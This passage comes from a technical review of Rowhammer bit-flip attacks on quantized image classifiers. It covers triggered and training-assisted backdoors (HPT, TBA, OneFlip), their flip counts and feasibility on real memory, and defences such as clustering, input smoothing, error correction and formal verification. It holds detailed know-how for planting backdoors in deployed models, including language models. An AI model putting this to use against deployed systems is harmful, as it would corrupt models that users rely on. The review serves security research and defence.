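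Some of these counts exceed the limits Bai and colleagues set, which were 10 flips for ResNet-18 and 20 for VGG-16. This is probably because the solver's stopping rule checks only whether the numbers have settled at 0 or 1. The flip limit is applied as a penalty, which a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh. An attacker with a strict limit on flips would therefore have to give the solver a lower one and check the result.

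HPT's closest rival is *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021), an attack designed for a visible patch. It makes the patch first and then searches greedily for bits to flip. Each step of the search picks the most sensitive set of weights or biases in the network, finds the value in it that is expected to have the largest effect, tries about 20 new settings for that value and keeps the best. The search repeats until the attack succeeds on 94% of images. The table compares the two attacks with class 2 as the target.

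| Network | ProFlip: success | Flips | Accuracy lost (points) | HPT: success | Flips | Accuracy lost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.9% | 12 | 2.8 | 98.7% | 10 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 16 | 1.6 | 93.8% | 10 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 94.5% | 20 | 3.3 | 82.2% | 23 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 94.3% | 15 | 1.4 | 97.6% | 14 | 4.3 |

Bai and colleagues took ProFlip's figures from its own paper, so the two attacks ran on separately trained networks and small differences in the table mean little. The VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, for example, had an accuracy of 89.7% before ProFlip's attack and 93.2% before HPT's. ProFlip also stops once it reaches its 94% goal, which limits its success rate. When Chen and colleagues raised the goal to 97% on ImageNet, the attack reached 97.4% with 19 flips and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy. HPT used five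 fewer flips for about the same success rate but lost 4.3 points. It lost only 0.9 points for class 0, so its main ImageNet result depends on a favourable target.

HPT needs about as many bit flips as ProFlip with a far less visible trigger, except on SVHN. That exception may arise because HPT, like TBT, attacks only the last layer. Chen and colleagues attribute TBT's poor SVHN results to this restriction, and they found that VGG-16 was easier to attack through the biases of an earlier layer.

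### Can people see the trigger?

To test this, Bai and colleagues took ten clean images from each of the three datasets and made five altered versions of each image, one per method: HPT, TBT, an older patch attack called TrojanNN, and semi-transparent versions of the two patch attacks. Fifteen people scored every altered image from 1 (very easy to tell from the original) to 5 (very hard), giving 2,250 scores.

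HPT averaged 4.0, or "hard" on the scale. TBT scored 1.0 and TrojanNN 1.1, while their transparent versions scored 2.4 and 2.7. The gap is large enough that the small number of participants hardly matters. Participants also saw the originals, which made the test stricter than most real situations, where nobody has the original to compare.

The participants scored only altered images, so the study cannot establish whether 4.0 is close to what an unchanged image would get. "Hardly perceptible" is a fair description of the trigger, but the study does not show that it is invisible.

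Bai and colleagues also compared heatmaps. In their examples, the network concentrates on the patch in TBT's images but on the main object in HPT's, much as in clean images. They do not report how well a classifier like the one that caught TBT detects HPT, which would have been a better test.

### How much do the flips contribute?

A trigger can mislead a network that nobody has tampered with. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern, added to almost any photograph, usually changes such a network's answer. An attacker who uses a triggered bit-flip attack can already alter the image, and so may not need to alter the memory.

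HPT's trigger closely resembles an existing attack of this kind. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) also combined one noise pattern with one smooth flow field for all images. Without changing any weights, they misled networks on up to 90.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.24% of ImageNet images. However, they counted any wrong answer as a success, which is easier to achieve than a chosen answer.

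Bai and colleagues measured how often HPT's trigger alone makes the network predict the target class. They also tested a version that designs the trigger first and then chooses the bit flips.

| Network | Trigger alone | Trigger first, then flips | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 90.5% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 64.7% | 74.6% | 78.0% |
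| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.5% | 89.2% | 95.2% |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the flips added only 3.2 percentage points to the attack's success rate. Raising the noise strength ε from 0.04 to 0.05 helped more, increasing success to 97.9% with six flips instead of 12. At ε = 0.01, the flips achieved almost nothing. The attack succeeded on 10.4% of images, and about a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images already belong to the target class. It is hard to see why an attacker would corrupt memory for such a small gain.

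The flips matter much more on ImageNet, where they cut the failure rate from 29.5% to 4.8%. Forcing a chosen answer with faint noise alone is harder there, and *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (2019) also reports lower success on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) reports a 53.4% success rate for a chosen class on Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, compared with 52% for an earlier method. These figures are only a rough guide because the networks differ, but they suggest that HPT's 95.2% would be difficult to reach without changing the weights. Optimising the trigger and the flips together rather than in turn also helps most on ImageNet, with a gain of six points.

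Visible patches raise the same question. Bai and colleagues varied the size of TSA's patch on the 8-bit ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10:

| Patch | Success | Flips | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6×6 | 95.02% | 14.9 | 51.84% |
| 8×8 | 95.18% | 9.6 | 75.40% |
| 10×10 | 95.67% | 4.3 | 88.82% |
| 12×12 | 98.61% | 1.5 | 91.43% |
| 14×14 | 99.82% | 0.4 | 92.00% |
| 16×16 | 99.99% | 0.1 | 92.15% |

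The 16×16 patch, which covers a quarter of the image, needed 0.1 flips on average over ten target classes, with a standard deviation of 0.30. This means the attack flipped one bit for one class and changed no weights for the other nine. The 14×14 patch also needed no flips for nine of the ten classes, since its average of 0.4 and standard deviation of 1.20 are only possible if a single class needed four flips.

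At the other end of the table, the 6×6 patch needed 14.9 flips and ruined the network. The number of flips therefore measures how much of the attack the patch can't achieve alone, and the flip counts of two triggered attacks are comparable only if their triggers are equally strong. ProFlip's patch was weaker on its own, reaching the target class on 50.96% of CIFAR-10 images and 44.22% of ImageNet images with an unaltered ResNet-18. Its flips supplied roughly half of its final success, so ProFlip's results justify attacking the weights much better than HPT's results on CIFAR-10 do.

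### Defences against triggered attacks

Bai and colleagues tested TSA against piece-wise clustering and double-width networks, the two defences they had used in 2021. Clustering raised the number of flips from 4.5 to 9.9 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.4 to 63.6 on ImageNet, but the attack still succeeded on 92.08% and 99.94% of images. The attack became easier to notice on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 63.62% to 56.83%. TBT reduced the clustered ImageNet network to 0.10% accuracy, so its recorded success rate of 100% only means that the network gave the same answer for every image. Doubling the width gave little protection, since TSA needed 9.3 flips on CIFAR-10 and 11.0 on ImageNet.

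Bai and colleagues also tested HPT against a stronger form of clustering, which lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 88.6% before any attack. HPT's success rate fell to 86.6% with 12 flips, but recovered to 93.2% when they raised the limit and the attack used 43. Making an attacker flip 31 more bits does not justify losing six points of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues propose hiding the most sensitive weights by storing them as factors that the computer multiplies together when needed. This cut ProFlip's success rate on ResNet-18 from 97.9% to 73.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 94.3% to 67.1% for ImageNet, even though the attack flipped more than 100 bits in each case. In ResNet-18, they hid the last layer's weights. TSA and HPT also make their changes in that layer, so the defence might hinder both.

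But even if protecting the memory prevented every flip, HPT's trigger would still succeed on about 90.9% of images on CIFAR-10 and 70.5% on ImageNet, judging by the results on unaltered networks.

Defences that clean up the input are therefore a natural choice against HPT. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in 2×2 blocks cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 64.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.7% to 89.9%. Reducing the number of colour levels cut the success rate to 65.6%, but it also lowered accuracy to 67.8%, which is too low for practical use. Averaging looks more promising, though Bai and colleagues tested it only against an attacker who did not expect it. An attacker who knew about the averaging could account for it when optimising the trigger, and would probably regain some of the lost success rate.

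## An attack prepared during training, and the limits of real memory

The attacks of 2021 and 2022 assume that an attacker can flip any combination of bits. In 2023, Dong and colleagues, including Xia, objected that Rowhammer does not work this way. They cite the tool from Yao, Rakin and Fan's *DeepHammer* (2020), the first hardware attack on quantized networks. They say this tool can flip only one bit in each 4 KB of memory, and that flipping several neighbouring bits takes far longer and is less likely to work. They therefore consider most existing bit-flip attacks impractical.

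The memory chip limits the attack because only some of its cells are weak enough to flip, and their positions are fixed. Operating systems allocate memory in 4 KB blocks called pages, so the attacker needs the victim's data to be on a page with a weak cell in exactly the right position. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports that a 128 MB sample of memory always contained a suitable page for attacks that needed one flip per page, but never for attacks that needed several.

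A rough calculation, which does not appear in any of these papers, shows why the second flip is so much harder. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found 8,855 cells that could flip from 0 to 1 in 256 MB of DDR4, a common type of computer memory. This memory has 65,536 pages of 32,768 bits each. If the weak cells are spread evenly, the chance that some page has one at a chosen position is about 24%, but the chance that some page has them at two chosen positions is about one in 900,000. Searching 8 GB would make the first match almost certain, but the chance of the second would still be only about one in 28,000.

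### Would the earlier attacks fit?

The group's papers do not apply the 4 KB limit to their own earlier flip counts, but the effect can be calculated from the row sizes. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, each of the two rows that the 2021 attack changes has 512 one-byte weights. If each row is stored contiguously, it touches at most two pages. The two rows together touch at most four, which is too few for the attack's average of 7.37 flips on ImageNet. VGG-16's rows are 4,096 bytes long and also touch at most two pages each, so its roughly 70 flips would not fit either.

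HPT, the 2022 attack with the faint trigger, can flip bits anywhere in the last layer. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, that layer is about 512 KB, or 125 pages, so the ten flips might each be on a separate page. Ten flips placed at random would all land on different pages about 70% of the time. But HPT does not choose them at random, its objective has no term to keep them apart, and many of the useful ones are probably in the target class's row. On CIFAR-10, the last layer of ResNet-18 is only about 5 KB, so the 12 flips HPT used there could not all be on separate pages.

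The group could have added the limit to its optimisation problem by allowing at most one flip per page. *Don't Knock!* had used this restriction a year before HPT appeared. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) later kept flips 4 KB apart in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, an attack on vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. The attack flips bits in the step sizes, each of which multiplies many weights. With 50 flips, it succeeded on more than 90% of images for every model tested. Triggered attacks can therefore work with spaced flips, but the two rows of the 2021 attack have room for at most four.

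### A released model and its malicious twin

Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by preparing the attack before the victim receives the network. In their training-assisted attack (TBA), the attacker creates two versions of a classifier that differ in as few bits as possible. The released version classifies everything normally, including the image the attacker wants misclassified. The other version puts that image in the target class. After a victim installs the released version, the attacker flips the bits that differ between the two.

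Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an ordinary network gives the attacked image a logit of 6 for its true class and 4 for the target. Before release, the attacker adjusts the weights until the logits are 5.1 and 5.0, so the network still classifies the image correctly, but by a margin of only 0.1. In a layer with a step size of 0.01, flipping a bit worth 16 steps changes a weight by 0.16. If that weight multiplies a feature with the value 2.5, the target's logit rises by 0.4 to 5.4, and the network picks the target class.

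The bits of both versions are now unknowns. Let *b* be the released version's bits in the rows for the true and target classes, and $\hat b$ the malicious version's bits in the same rows. The problem is

$$\min_{b,\hat b}\ \mathcal{L}_b(b,\hat b)+\lambda_1\left(\mathcal{L}_m(\hat b)+\mathcal{L}_i(b)\right)+\lambda_2\lVert b-\hat b\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b,\hat b\in\{0,1\}^{2CQ}$$

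$\mathcal{L}_b$ adds up the cross-entropy of both versions on ordinary images. $\mathcal{L}_m$ penalises the malicious version unless it puts the attacked image in the target class, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ penalises the released version unless it gives the correct class. The last term penalises each bit that differs between the two versions, replacing the fixed limit on flips used in 2021. Dong and colleagues set its weight λ₂ to 30.

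They solve this binary integer program with the same box and sphere as before. Each round updates the malicious version and then the released one, while the last term pulls the two together. The method keeps the pair with the fewest differences in which each version gives its intended answer for the attacked image.

The attacker can download an already trained network, change two rows of its last layer and publish the result, so the term "training-assisted" slightly overstates what the attacker has to do.

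### What one flip achieves

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per network and prepared a separate pair of models for each image. They gave every method the same small sets of ordinary images as in 2021. The table shows their results for 8-bit networks, with T-BFA adapted to attack a single image through the last layer. The flip counts cover the flips that the attacker makes on the victim's device.

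| Network and original accuracy | Attack | Success | Flips | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 95.37% | TBA | 100% | 1.17 | 92.06% |
| | TA-LBF | 97.2% | 73.16 | 91.93% |
| | T-BFA | 100% | 38.32 | 91.74% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, 93.64% | TBA | 100% | 1.04 | 89.03% |
| | TA-LBF | 99.9% | 32.89 | 90.02% |
| | T-BFA | 100% | 8.75 | 87.84% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet, 73.14% | TBA | 99.5% | 1.02 | 72.89% |
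| | TA-LBF | 100% | 6.85 | 73.03% |
| | T-BFA | 100% | 17.37 | 72.88% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet, 74.16% | TBA | 100% | 1.15 | 74.09% |
| | TA-LBF | 97.1% | 90.87 | 74.06% |
| | T-BFA | 100% | 98.04 | 73.95% |

The 4-bit results are similar, with averages between 1.02 and 1.18 flips. Since every successful attack needs at least one flip, an average of 1.18 means at least 82% of those attacks needed exactly one.

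On ResNet-18, the malicious version still differs from the original network by about 48 bits, but the attacker makes nearly all of those changes before release. On VGG-16, flipping about one bit lowered the released network's accuracy from 92.43% to 89.03%, or roughly 340 more errors among 10,000 test images. Making one network misclassify four chosen images took 6.17 flips and lowered its accuracy to 75.59%.

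These results also cast doubt on the 2021 comparison, in which Bai and colleagues reported that TA-LBF needed 7.40 flips for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, about half as many as T-BFA. Dong and colleagues used TA-LBF's published settings but found that it needed 32.89 flips, almost four times as many as T-BFA. The comparison changed partly because they gave T-BFA the easier task of misclassifying one image, but that does not explain why TA-LBF's count more than quadrupled. The two teams trained their networks separately, and flip counts seem to depend heavily on such details.

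When Dong and colleagues ran the older attacks on their released ResNet-18, T-BFA needed 1.01 flips and TA-LBF used 6.55. One flip was usually enough, which supports the suspicion that TA-LBF's count is high partly because its search starts with a limit of five flips.

TBA needs few flips mainly because the attacker can alter the network in advance, not because of the joint optimisation. Dong and colleagues also built a training-assisted version of T-BFA, in which the attacker makes 7.75 changes to VGG-16 before release and needs 1.01 flips afterwards. The total of 8.76 and the final accuracy of 87.84% almost exactly match ordinary T-BFA, so the attacker appears to be running T-BFA and releasing the network one flip before it finishes. TBA keeps about one percentage point more accuracy, a modest gain.

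### Detection, fine-tuning and the price of the attack

Dong and colleagues tested whether a victim could spot a released model with DF-TND, a backdoor detector that searches for inputs that make a class's logit rise unusually far. It flagged none of the 100 released models in any of eight settings. This is unsurprising, because a released model contains no backdoor yet and classifies even the attacked image correctly. A victim with a trusted copy of the original network could do better by comparing the weights, which would reveal even a few changed bits.

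Fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on the victim's own images, works better. After 5,000 rounds of training on 128 images, the prepared flips still succeeded in 31.8% of cases on the 8-bit ResNet-18 and 51.3% on the 8-bit VGG-16. On the 4-bit versions, the rates were 21.2% and 25.7%. Dong and colleagues note that the attacker can then search again and find an attack that needs few flips, for example 3.49 with TA-LBF on the 8-bit ResNet-18. But the attacker would first have to learn the fine-tuned weights, which the victim has no reason to publish.

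The attacker in TBA knows every weight because they wrote them, whereas the earlier papers assume this knowledge. But the attacker also needs access to the network before release and a way to corrupt memory on the victim's machine afterwards. Dong and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could be an employee who trains a company's models, or an outsider who publishes a model online and waits for someone to install it. The outsider would still have to get a program running on the same machine as the model.

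An attacker who controls training could instead plant an ordinary backdoor without touching the memory. TBA is better for the attacker only if the victim checks the network carefully before installing it and pays little attention to it afterwards. Dong and colleagues found no effective defence, but they advise using only trusted models and monitoring them once deployed. Monitoring would also help against the group's other attacks.

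TBA also requires the attacker to choose particular bits before knowing which memory chips the victim has. Even when the attack needs only one flip, that flip must hit a chosen bit, and by the earlier estimate, a 256 MB sample of memory would contain a match for it only about a quarter of the time. The attacker can improve the odds by searching more memory.

### Attacks on real memory

Xia does not seem to have published another bit-flip paper since 2023. Other groups have since carried out bit-flip attacks on real memory, often with goals that give the attacker more choice of which bit to flip.

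Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked networks that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. They flipped bits in the programs' instructions instead of the weights, so the attacker needed to know a network's structure but not its weights. Each program had 16,599 vulnerable bits on average, any one of which could reduce a classifier to guessing or badly distort an image generator's output. Many of these bits were vulnerable in every program with the same structure, and about 70% of those the team found in its own copies also worked in the victim's program.

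They then ran the attack on DDR4 memory, five times on each of nine programs, with no more than one flip per page. Of these 45 runs, 71.1% succeeded with the first flip and 95.6% within three. The average was 1.4 flips, and quantized networks were barely harder to break than the others. The results are impressive, but they are not evidence that the attacks by Xia's group would work on real hardware. The aim in these runs was to destroy accuracy, so the attacker could use any vulnerable bit that could be flipped in the memory. The 2021 attack requires flipping several particular bits, and a flip in the wrong place may change how the network classifies other images, which the attack is designed to avoid.

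In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this freedom matters. They considered 1 GiB of unusually robust memory, with only about 86 weak cells. The chance of hitting one exact bit was 0.26%, but the chance of hitting any bit in a suitable group of parameters was at least 94.8% for each of the six image and sound classifiers they examined. Their attack targets the few parameters that quantized networks keep at high precision, such as 32-bit biases. In ResNet-18, one random flip among these parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, compared with zero for a flip among the 8-bit weights. Quantization therefore protects a network from random flips only because most flips land in the weights.

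On a real machine, the same attack reduced the median accuracy of four language models to 25% on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing, even though the attacker did not know their weights. *SBFA* (2025) also presents an attack that breaks language models with a single flip, but the attacker chooses the bit carefully. *TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack that allows up to 50 flips in a language model's last layer, and *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted attacks to systems in which a language model carries out tasks in several stages. The latter cites the group's 2021 attack and HPT.

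*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the goals of Xia's group. Its attack, OneFlip, plants a triggered backdoor in a full-precision network (one with 32-bit floating-point weights) without any control over training. Flipping one bit in a weight's exponent can turn 0.75 into 1.5, which is large compared with the other weights in the last layer. The attacker then designs a trigger that raises the feature multiplied by this weight, for example from 0.1 to 10, so that their product adds 15 to the target class's logit. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of images on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 percentage points.

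Li and colleagues report reproducing the necessary memory faults on DDR3 and DDR4. Their method finds many usable weights, so the attacker has a better chance of matching one to a weak cell. They also adapted TBA to full-precision networks, where it needed between 5,219 and 8,254 flips. The method therefore does not carry over easily to those networks, though this result is little evidence of how well it works on the quantized networks it was designed for. For quantized networks, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes SOLEFLIP, which also plants a backdoor with one flip after training. If both attacks work as reported, a one-flip backdoor no longer requires control of training. TBA's remaining advantage is that it needs no trigger in the image.

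Real memory can also flip bits the attacker did not choose. *ROBBIN* (2026) criticises earlier backdoor attacks for ignoring the full set of flips a particular device produces. In an 8-bit network, an accidental flip in a weight's top bit can overwhelm the attack's intended effect. The group's success rates and accuracy figures are all based on the assumption that no accidental flips happen.

### Graphics processors and error correction

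Large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first Rowhammer flips on NVIDIA GPUs. These flips lowered the accuracy of some networks by up to 80%, but there were only about 16 per gigabyte. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised this to between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, close to the highest rates for ordinary computer memory.

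NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory as a defence, which stores extra check bits with the data. On these GPUs, it appears to repair one flip in every 16 bytes and detect two, while three can pass unnoticed. With error correction off, Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and only two triple flips across the four GPUs. With it on, they could still crash one GPU about once an hour. They also gained control of the system, which earlier GPU attacks had managed only without error correction.

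Error correction remains useful against attacks on weights. It repairs the single flip that TBA and OneFlip depend on, and an attacker would need three flips within the same 16 bytes to change a weight unnoticed. *BARE-AI* (2026) points out that clustered flips can get past simple error correction, and proposes performance monitors built into the hardware. But an attacker who uses memory faults to take over the whole system could probably overwrite the weights directly, so the number of flips would no longer matter.

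### Proving that a network withstands a flip

Most defences make an attack harder without ruling it out. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which is designed to prove that no flip of a given kind can change a network's answer. The user specifies a set of inputs, how many parameters an attacker may alter and how many bits may flip in each. By default, the attacker may alter one parameter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues base this assumption on the difficulty of flipping several bits and on TBA's success with one.

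The tool first replaces the parameter under attack with the range of values it could take. In a 4-bit network, for example, a stored −1 can become −2, −3, −5 or 7 after one flip. The tool then calculates bounds on the network's outputs over that range. If the bounds show that the correct class always scores highest, the proof is complete. If they are too loose to show this, the tool turns the question into a mixed-integer program, which a standard solver can solve exactly if it has enough time.

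Zhang, Huang and colleagues proved most of their ordinary test networks safe for the inputs they specified. The networks had 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and handled handwritten digits or aircraft collision avoidance. The researchers also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The image classifiers that Xia's group attacked have millions of weights.

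A proof also covers only the inputs that the user specifies. In TBA, the victim does not know which image the attacker has chosen, so they could prove the network safe for thousands of images without checking that one.
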